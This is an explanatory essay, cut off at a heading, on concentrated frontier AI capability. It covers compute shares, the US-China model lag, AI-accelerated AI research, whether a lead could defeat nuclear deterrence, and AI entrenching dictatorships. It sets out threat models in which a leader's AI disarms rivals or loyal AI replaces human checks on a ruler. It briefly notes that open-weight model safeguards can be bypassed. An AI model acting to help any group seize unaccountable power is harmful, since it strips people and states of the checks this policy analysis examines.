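# Authoritarian states, concentrated AI capability and the case for international coordination on access

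## Frontier AI, who holds it, and the argument for coordinating access

A frontier system is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them, and a few American companies build the strongest. Some researchers, officials and company heads think this concentration could give a dictatorship, a company or an elected government power that nobody could later take back. They conclude that states should agree on who may build such systems and who may use them. Critics reply that the danger is overstated, that staying ahead is the better protection, or that rival states would never keep such an agreement. Much of the dispute depends on what a government can withhold from others and how large anyone's lead is.

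### Chips, training and weights

Frontier AI systems need compute, the computing capacity used to train and run them, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A few companies dominate the supply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the American chip designer Nvidia accounts for more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

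Training uses compute to produce a model, which is a very large set of numbers that start out random. In the first stage, called pre-training, developers have the model predict the next fragment of each passage of text and shift every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous quantity of text, the model can write, reason and program. In post-training, developers adjust the same numbers further, for instance by setting the model problems and rewarding successful attempts. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic would rise from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67 per cent to 7 per cent.

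A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, even if they could not have trained it.

Most people use a model without having its weights. They send a request over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, while the cost of training it is the same however many people use it and has to be paid first. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the computing cluster behind it will rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. Few organisations can afford that, though hundreds of millions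 of people can use the resulting model.

### Three kinds of access

"Access" to AI can mean three different things, and a policy that blocks one may leave the others open.

- **Access to chips** is the ability to buy compute or rent it. An actor with enough chips can train models of its own. Renting matters because an export control, a law requiring a government licence before goods, software or technology pass to foreign countries or persons, may stop a chip at the border and still let a foreign customer use it from afar. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, notes that US rules generally permit Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening.
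- **Access to weights** means possession of a copy of the model. Some developers publish theirs, and a model whose weights anyone may download is an open-weight model. Other developers keep their weights secret, so that an outsider would have to steal them.
- **Access to use** means permission to send requests to a model that runs on someone else's servers. The owner of the servers can filter the requests, keep records of them, or close the account.

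A US government test from July 2026 shows the difference. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the American models through their providers' cloud services, but downloaded the Chinese models' weights from a public website and ran them on servers it controlled. The Chinese developers had no part in this arrangement and could not have ended it. They also could not have enforced their safety rules, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards.

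The distinction matters in practice to countries without a frontier developer. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between "dependency", in which a state relies on American or Chinese systems that the supplier can degrade, restrict or cut off, and "weakness", in which it avoids those systems and falls behind the states that use them. Because Abecassis and colleagues argue for a joint project among mid-sized powers, they have reason to present both options as bad, but the supplier's ability to cut off use follows directly from how the servers work.

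### Who holds the compute

No public register of AI chips exists, so every national share is an estimate. The most widely circulated figures put the United States at 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China at 15 per cent and the European Union at 5 per cent. Abecassis and colleagues describe these as shares of global capacity, but the figures come from Epoch AI's list of known chip clusters as of May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind that list, describes them more narrowly as shares of "total performance in our dataset".

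The dataset covers only a small part of the world's chips. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak operations per second divided by those of Nvidia's H100. The national totals in the blueprint's chart add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million worldwide, so the familiar percentages are based on roughly a twelfth of the total. The Federal Reserve (2026), which draws on Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

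Newer counts based on chip sales and customs records put China's share of the world's AI compute somewhere between 5 and 11 per cent, so the older figure of 15 per cent looks too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a separate median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, or about a third of all the compute in China, which would raise the 5 per cent to roughly 8. The same collection reports an October 2026 analysis of customs records that tracks where chips ended up instead of who owns them. It found that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*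 uses Epoch's ownership data but counts gigawatts of electricity, which gives a larger share to owners of less efficient chips, and puts China at about 11 per cent.

Within the United States, very few companies own the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google alone about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from such companies. Owning chips and building frontier models are thus partly separate businesses. Epoch AI also finds that much of the world's AI compute does not go to the top developers, though their share is growing.

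Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the AI world "bipolar". In *The AI Balance of Power*, he names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation, and compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms, including DeepSeek. Other prominent Chinese developers include Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

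### How far ahead the United States is

Compute is only an input to AI development, so researchers compare the models themselves using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They measure the gap between two models by how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which every frontier model since 2023 has been American. It finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

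CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, at that time the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. Its method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated capability and difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each model a single capability score. DeepSeek's score was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, and two of the tests were not public, so developers could hardly have tuned their models to those two.

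CAISI belongs to the government of one of the competitors, but others have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* examined open-weight models from all countries and found them 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The estimate evidently depends on the choice of test, and it also varies by field. In general ability, CAISI's July assessment matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to an American model six months older, while in cyber operations it matched GLM-5.2 to one only four months older.

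Some analysts report the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a difference of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's index. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports 3 per cent from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on one benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. A lag of many months can still produce such small differences, because all good models score near the top on an easy test. In CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best American model led by 100 per cent to 97 on a mathematics contest and by 78 to 44 on an unpublished software test. User votes also make the gap look small. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces a November 2026 ranking from Arena, a site where users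 vote blind between two answers. The best Chinese model ranked 22nd, but on the usual reading of such scores, users would still prefer its answer to the leader's about 44 times in 100.

Even when analysts agree on a test, they must choose how to convert scores into months. Developers release models at irregular intervals, and a follower's model rarely matches the score of an earlier American model exactly. Comparing it with the next weaker American model overstates the lag, while comparing it with the next stronger one understates it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth lines fitted through both sets of models. The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. At the 14 index points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier after September 2024, a gap of 8 points equals nearly seven months. For open-weight models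 in 2026, Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 points but a lag of only four months, as one would expect if the frontier had been moving faster than 14 points a year.

The latest estimates disagree. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. A week earlier, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the Chinese lag could reach nine months. After a summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but did not say how he measured the lead. The benchmark estimates from 2026 range from about three to eight months. They compare only released models, so they would miss a stronger system that a laboratory in either country had kept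 private.

### What counts as an authoritarian state

An authoritarian state is one whose rulers cannot be removed by free and fair elections and face few independent checks. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre whose data political scientists use widely, sorts countries into two authoritarian types, closed and electoral autocracies, and two democratic types, electoral and liberal democracies. In a closed autocracy, citizens do not choose the chief executive or the legislature in multiparty elections. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not free or fair enough to threaten the rulers. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections and the freedoms of speech and association they require. A liberal democracy also protects individual rights and has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. China is a closed autocracy. According to Segal, its technology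 firms do not always share the state's interests, but the Communist Party is in command.

The four labels simplify differences of degree, and countries move between them. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships into the 1980s. In 2020, V-Dem stopped counting Hungary as a democracy, though it remained a member of the European Union. Such changes complicate any rule that grants access by type of regime. If a partner's government turns authoritarian, a supplier can close an account but cannot recall a copy of the weights it has already shared.

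### The argument in six premises

The case for international coordination on access has six steps.

1. **A lead in AI could give decisive power.** In the strongest version the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals and stay dominant. People who expect this usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly all domains. (Since the September summit the White House has also used "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general.)
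2. **Few actors will hold the systems that matter.**
3. **Some of them would use that power to rule without check, perhaps irreversibly.** The fear is of power concentration, in which a small group gains control over others that existing checks can no longer limit or reverse, and then of lock-in, a state of affairs that has become extremely hard to undo. The group could be a dictatorship, the leadership of a company, or an elected government that has slipped its constraints.
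4. **Access can be controlled.** Somebody is able to decide who obtains the chips, holds the weights or uses the running model, and to make the decision stick.
5. **Control by one state alone is not enough, or creates the same danger.** Other states can build their own systems or find other suppliers. If they cannot, the controlling state itself holds the power that premise 3 warns about.
6. **Workable agreements exist.** States could find terms that each has reason to accept, with adequate verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement.

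If all six premises hold, states should jointly decide who may build and use frontier systems, rather than leave this to one government or to the companies. The first three premises alone could also support a different policy, such as racing to lead.

Premises 1, 5 and 6 draw the most disagreement. On premise 1, Segal reports that many leaders of frontier laboratories think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, while other researchers doubt it. Premise 5 conflicts with a view common in Washington and in the industry, that a wide lead for the right side is itself the safeguard. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that democracies have room to slow down safely. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. On premise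 6, the September summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a promise of further talks, and Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

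## Whether a lead in AI could become lasting dominance

States have led in important technologies before without coming to dominate other states. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and it did not use those four years to subdue the Soviet Union. People who think a lead in AI could matter more argue that AI could take over the work of improving AI. The leader would then pull away from its rivals and turn the resulting systems into military and economic power before anyone caught up.

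### What makes an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, use it in Bostrom's sense, to mean technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, include duration in their definition, under which the holder can indefinitely secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power".

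A state with an ordinary military lead can win most of the wars it might fight, and one with an ordinary economic lead can outspend others and set the terms of trade. In both cases, rivals can still refuse its demands, do it serious harm or catch up later. The American atomic monopoly ended after four years, too soon to count as lasting dominance. The United States now has the strongest armed forces in the world, but Russia could still destroy American cities in reply to an attack. Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive advantage would have to reduce the expected harm from such a reply to a level it finds acceptable.

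### How a small lead could grow

AI research consists largely of thinking up changes to a model or its training, writing the code, running experiments on chips and interpreting the results. As models get better at these tasks, the developer hands more of them to the models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a loop in which the next model arrives sooner, does a larger share of the work, and so speeds up development of the model after it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it runs very fast. Copying adds to the effect, because a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, whereas a human researcher takes decades to educate.

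Forecasters usually mark one point on this path as the moment when research is automated. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call it the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The first developer to get there speeds up while its rivals still work at close to their old pace.

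The leader would then have to convert better models into power over others. Patell and Guest mention devastating cyber-attacks, new kinds of weapon and finely designed influence campaigns. MacAskill and Hadshar go further and imagine a project that automates almost the whole economy, builds an army very quickly, disarms other powers without bloodshed and keeps everyone else from developing superintelligence. They call this speculative and think the outcome depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how well the project can manage without outsiders such as chip suppliers.

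### What a lead of seven months could become

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average in Epoch AI's index, so seven months makes a convenient example. Suppose the leader automates its AI research on 1 January and the rival does so on 1 August. Suppose also that automation makes the leader's progress ten times faster. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the leader's advance by 1 August is

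speed-up × lag = 10 × 7 = 70 months.

That is nearly six years of progress. For comparison, ChatGPT was only four years old at the end of 2026.

After 1 August the rival speeds up tenfold as well. The gap stays at 70 months of progress at the old pace, but the rival now covers that in seven months, so the leader holds each new capability alone for seven months. To gain lasting dominance, the leader must use that time to stop the rival or slow it down permanently. If progress reaches a limit, the rival catches up seven months after the leader gets there.

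The figure of 70 is also sensitive to the assumptions behind it:

| Change to the example | Leader's lead on 1 August, in months of old-pace progress |
|---|---|
| No change | 70 |
| The leader's pace climbs evenly from normal to tenfold over the seven months | about 39 |
| The rival already works at twice the old pace, with help from weaker AI | 35 |
| The rival steals the leader's weights on 1 March, then advances at half the leader's speed | 25 |
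| The leader's pace only doubles | 14 |
| The rival copies every advance one month later | 10 |

Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the weights too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Theft would immediately bring a rival level with the leader, but whether it stayed level would depend mainly on compute. A rival with as many chips as the leader could keep up, while one with far fewer would have to run fewer copies of the AI researcher and fewer experiments, though nobody knows how much that would slow it down.

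Copying without theft is less reliable. Rivals learn from published papers, from staff who change employers and from using released models. A leader that kept its best system private and published nothing would cut off much of this learning. It could also extend its lead without outsiders noticing, since public benchmarks cover only released models.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

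The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed staff about 15 times. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

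The main support for this is an index that combines many test scores. It rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR put the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When it changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR acknowledged that the index might exaggerate the improvement because it consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check.

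AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's own contribution to research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the later acceleration at Anthropic, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October 2026. Outsiders cannot check that guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if employees write code 12 times faster, research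 speeds up by less, because they still have to wait for experiments to finish.

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, the pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of fragments and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. The loss began to fall much faster in 2026. OpenAI links its models' sudden success with open mathematical problems to a model with a loss of about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability given to the right fragment from about 40 to 47 per cent.

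Automation explains only part of that. In a footnote to its post, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports, OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. The contrast with earlier years also makes overall progress look more uneven than it was. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while post-training produced most of the progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that it tests on a small amount of text.

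Records of what AI agents get done on their own are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 25 per cent of attempts to write the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's data that the length of real tasks agents can handle has grown far more slowly than predicted from benchmark trends.

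METR also gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up training in a contest where the code was already well optimised, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best two gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR's rough estimate for human contributors was $2,500 per percentage point, so $10,000 spent on them would have gained about 4 per cent. The two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, are weaker than the ones Anthropic was using by October.

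In the seven-month example, doubling the pace gives a lead of 14 months, and METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times gives 9 to 21 months. Even these figures assume that the rival has not accelerated. A lead of that size is valuable but far short of 70 months, so the case for a decisive advantage depends on the acceleration continuing.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate from METR's findings that AI is making AI progress 1.7 times faster. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave them dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their fuller model, which lets automation speed up further automation, gave a median of February 2027 when they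 kept only the runs that matched that 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4 per cent, and they have not settled on why it was wrong. Mowshowitz shares much of their alarm, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

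METR saw no clear bottleneck that would halt progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The 2026 evidence makes a large speed-up plausible enough to plan for, but is not yet enough to determine whether the number in the example should be 3 or 10.

### From better models to power over others

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the models. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between inventing AI methods, developing applications and adopting them, each of which has its own timescale. They expected the large economic and social effects to take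 decades.

On this view, 70 months of extra progress in a laboratory could leave the balance of power between states largely unchanged. An air force needs tested aircraft and crews who trust them. New fighters and submarines commonly take more than a decade to go from design to service, while the leader in the example has seven months. The delay would also give other states time to bargain. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that these states could threaten war, or withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain, until the leader shared its model weights.

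The objection is weaker in some fields than in others. Cyber operations run on computers that already exist, and a developer can use its own AI systems for research without waiting for schools, hospitals or voters. MacAskill and Hadshar would add that a superintelligence could design the factories and manage their construction. That reply assumes that the AI can overcome the delays in dispute, and nobody has a comparable system on which to test this. Rivals have more time to respond when a route to dominance requires more new physical equipment.

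### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to a decisive advantage. A nuclear power deters attack by making sure it could still retaliate after a first strike, which is why it puts missiles on submarines and moving trucks. Patell and Guest cite several writers for the claim that sole possession of powerful AI might upset this arrangement, including Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to preserve a balance of AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues describe the fears that AI might find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence able to stop every missile.

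A calculation with invented numbers shows how reliable these methods would have to be. Suppose a state has 100 launchers with one missile each. An attacker destroys each launcher with probability *a* before it fires, and intercepts each missile that does get off the ground with probability *d*. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that nothing lands is

[1 − (1 − a)(1 − d)]¹⁰⁰.

An attacker that destroys 95 per cent of its enemy's 100 single-missile launchers and has no missile defence should expect five missiles to land. If it also has a defence that stops 90 per cent of the missiles, the chance that at least one lands is still about 39 per cent. That chance falls to about 1 per cent only when both figures reach 99 per cent. Even then, the attacker would be risking its cities on a system that it could never fully test beforehand.

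AI could plausibly improve every part of such an attack. Seawater blocks most light and radio waves, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, and AI could pick out faint patterns in the noise from many sensors. It could also search satellite images for trucks much faster than human analysts, and help interceptors tell warheads from decoys. The attacker would still have to install the sensors and build the interceptors. Meanwhile, the other side could make its submarines quieter or keep them in guarded waters, hide its trucks in tunnels, build dummies and add warheads. Light decoys are hard to tell from heavy warheads in space because there is no air to slow them down, so both follow the same path.

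According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that such countermeasures could thwart these attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. His paper, *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution*, appears in RAND's 2025 collection *The Artificial Intelligence Race and International Security*. The arithmetic supports Fearon's argument, because an attack would have to be nearly perfect when the defender needs only a few surviving missiles. Patell and Guest also cite forthcoming work by Coates, who examined the technical conditions and concluded that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not yield a decisive advantage.

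The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that weapons fail independently. A single flaw in the network that carries launch orders could disable many at once, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an adversary could use AI to threaten command and control. Nuclear states do prepare for broken communications. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as "dead hand", to ensure retaliation. Rendall and colleagues fear that weaker states might turn to automated launch decisions as they lose ground, which would protect deterrence but increase the risk of accidental war. Fearon's case also assumes that the weaker side recognises the threat and finishes its countermeasures in time, which is harder against an opponent whose AI is years ahead.

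A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent its own destruction, but hardly to prevent a rival from dominating world markets or winning over its trading partners. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and those without a nuclear-armed ally could not rely on this threat even for their own survival. A large lead in AI could therefore give one state unusual power over much of the world, but this would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage because the other nuclear powers could still refuse its orders.

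### What a government would have to believe

Fear of such an advantage can shape policy even if it is impossible to achieve. Patell and Guest, who consider how the United States might reassure its adversaries, identify three things an adversary might be uncertain about: whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would then use it to threaten the adversary's survival. A government that thought each had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all three at one in eight. A government that gave each a one in five chance would put it at less than 1 per cent. The first government might accept large losses and risks to avoid being overtaken, perhaps even those of a preventive attack, while the second would probably have more urgent concerns.

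Outsiders have little solid information for estimating these odds. States can use satellites to count missiles, but not to learn what an unreleased model can do, and if METR could not publish its best evidence about Anthropic, a foreign intelligence service may have to guess. Private ownership does not necessarily reassure outsiders either. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo outplayed the best humans at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, makes it easier to believe the worst about American intentions. Promises of restraint carry limited weight because the government that makes them may change, or may see its interests differently once no one can stop it.

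The same fear already influences American policy. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most mental work. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and worry that an American race would provoke China into one. They add that even a baseless fear of a first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis.

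How long a government expects a rival's lead to last also matters. Patell and Guest observe that an adversary might think an American advantage temporary because it expects to catch up in AI or gain strength in another field. The adversary would then need to feel safe only until the balance changed, which requires much less than trusting the United States forever.

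## How AI could make dictatorships harder to remove

Even a dictatorship far from world dominance could use AI to stay in power at home. The worry is that AI could remove the ways such regimes have usually ended. This worry combines three claims that need separate evidence: that AI helps dictators today, that it could make a regime permanent, and that a dictatorship could use it to spread its rule abroad.

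### How dictators lose power

Most dictators who fall lose power to people who worked for them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32.

Mass protests threaten dictators largely through their effect on insiders. In Bangladesh in August 2024, the army refused to suppress mass protests by force, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and nearly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million. The regime still collapsed in 1989, after its security forces did not shoot at demonstrators in Leipzig and the Soviet Union kept its troops in their barracks. Allies also abandon dictators when the economy fails, as Suharto's did in Indonesia in 1998. Dictators who keep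 power eventually die, and their heirs may not want to rule in the same way.

The economist Bryan Caplan observes in lecture notes that very few dictators have decided everything themselves, though Stalin in the Soviet Union and the Kims in North Korea come close. In almost all other dictatorships, many people have a say that the ruler cannot safely ignore.

### What loyalty costs

Selectorate theory, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, 2003), explains whom a ruler must keep content and what that costs. The selectorate is everyone who could join the winning coalition, the group whose backing the leader needs. In a democracy the coalition may be close to half the voters, too many to bribe, so it is cheaper for leaders to win support with schools, roads and courts that benefit everybody. A dictator may need only a few hundred generals,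 police chiefs and officials, and can reward them privately.

These backers stay loyal partly because the ruler could replace them. A challenger can offer them the whole treasury today, but someone who defects may have no place in the new regime tomorrow. A simplified version of the model leaves out public services. Let *R* be the state's yearly revenue, *W* the size of the coalition, *S* the size of the selectorate, *z* the yearly payment to each backer, and *δ* the value of a payment next year relative to one now. If a defector's chance of a lasting place under the challenger is *W/S*, a backer stays loyal when

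z/(1 − δ) ≥ R/W + δ(W/S) × z/(1 − δ).

The left side is the value of staying. The right side is the challenger's opening payment plus the uncertain payments after it. The smallest share of revenue that keeps the coalition loyal is therefore

Wz/R = (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S).

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, a ruler who needs 1,000 backers from a selectorate of 100,000 must give them about 10 per cent of revenue. If the selectorate has only 2,000 members, backers are harder to replace and their share rises to 18 per cent.

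AI could shrink the coalition, but the formula implies that this alone saves the ruler little. If the number of backers falls from 1,000 to ten in a selectorate of 100,000, the bill stays at about 10 per cent and fewer people share it. If AI replaces the 1,000 backers with five engineers, and only ten people in the country could do the engineers' job, the bill rises to 18 per cent. The ruler can stop paying only when nobody's defection matters.

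### Which dependences AI could remove

In a scenario Stead and Hobbs describe in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a head of state with loyal AI systems might no longer need the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could otherwise stage a coup. Ordinary people would also lose influence as machines took over their work as employees, soldiers and law enforcement officers.

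Surveillance makes it harder for opponents to organise, because plotters and protesters have to find one another before the police find them. The Stasi employed roughly one person for every 180 East Germans and still could not read everything it collected. Language models can sort through messages in bulk, although the state still needs people to make arrests.

**Automated administration** helps a ruler control officials, who can delay orders, steal or hide bad news. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank set up by the Australian government, describes an AI system for prosecutors in Shanghai. If the system recommends prosecution and the prosecutor disagrees, the prosecutor must explain why and send a form to a superior for approval. The state still needs the prosecutor, but it learns of each disagreement as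 it occurs.

**Automated force** would do the most to make dictatorships harder to remove, because many regimes have ended when soldiers refused to shoot. Drones and robots that obeyed every order would remove that check, and could also help a small group seize power. No government yet has an automated force that could hold a capital city without people to supply, repair and command the machines.

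**Automated labour** would weaken strikes and reduce the state's need for taxes on wages. It could also change why governments serve their people.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, a state can live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Spending on schools and health care then brings the state no return, so it loses a motive to provide them.

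The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of states that depend on oil or minerals to serve their citizens worse than states with varied economies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil supplies about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect automated economies to move towards the Saudi pattern, and think the effect could be worse than with oil, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, and its oil may run out.

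But oil states differ greatly. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014. Each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

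Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats that rulers face. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and used public services to win people over. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. A government that doesn't depend on taxes can therefore still have reason to look after its people, because it may fear revolt or defeat at the polls. The argument that it would neglect them is much stronger if automated policing also removes the fear of revolt.

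### What facial recognition did in China

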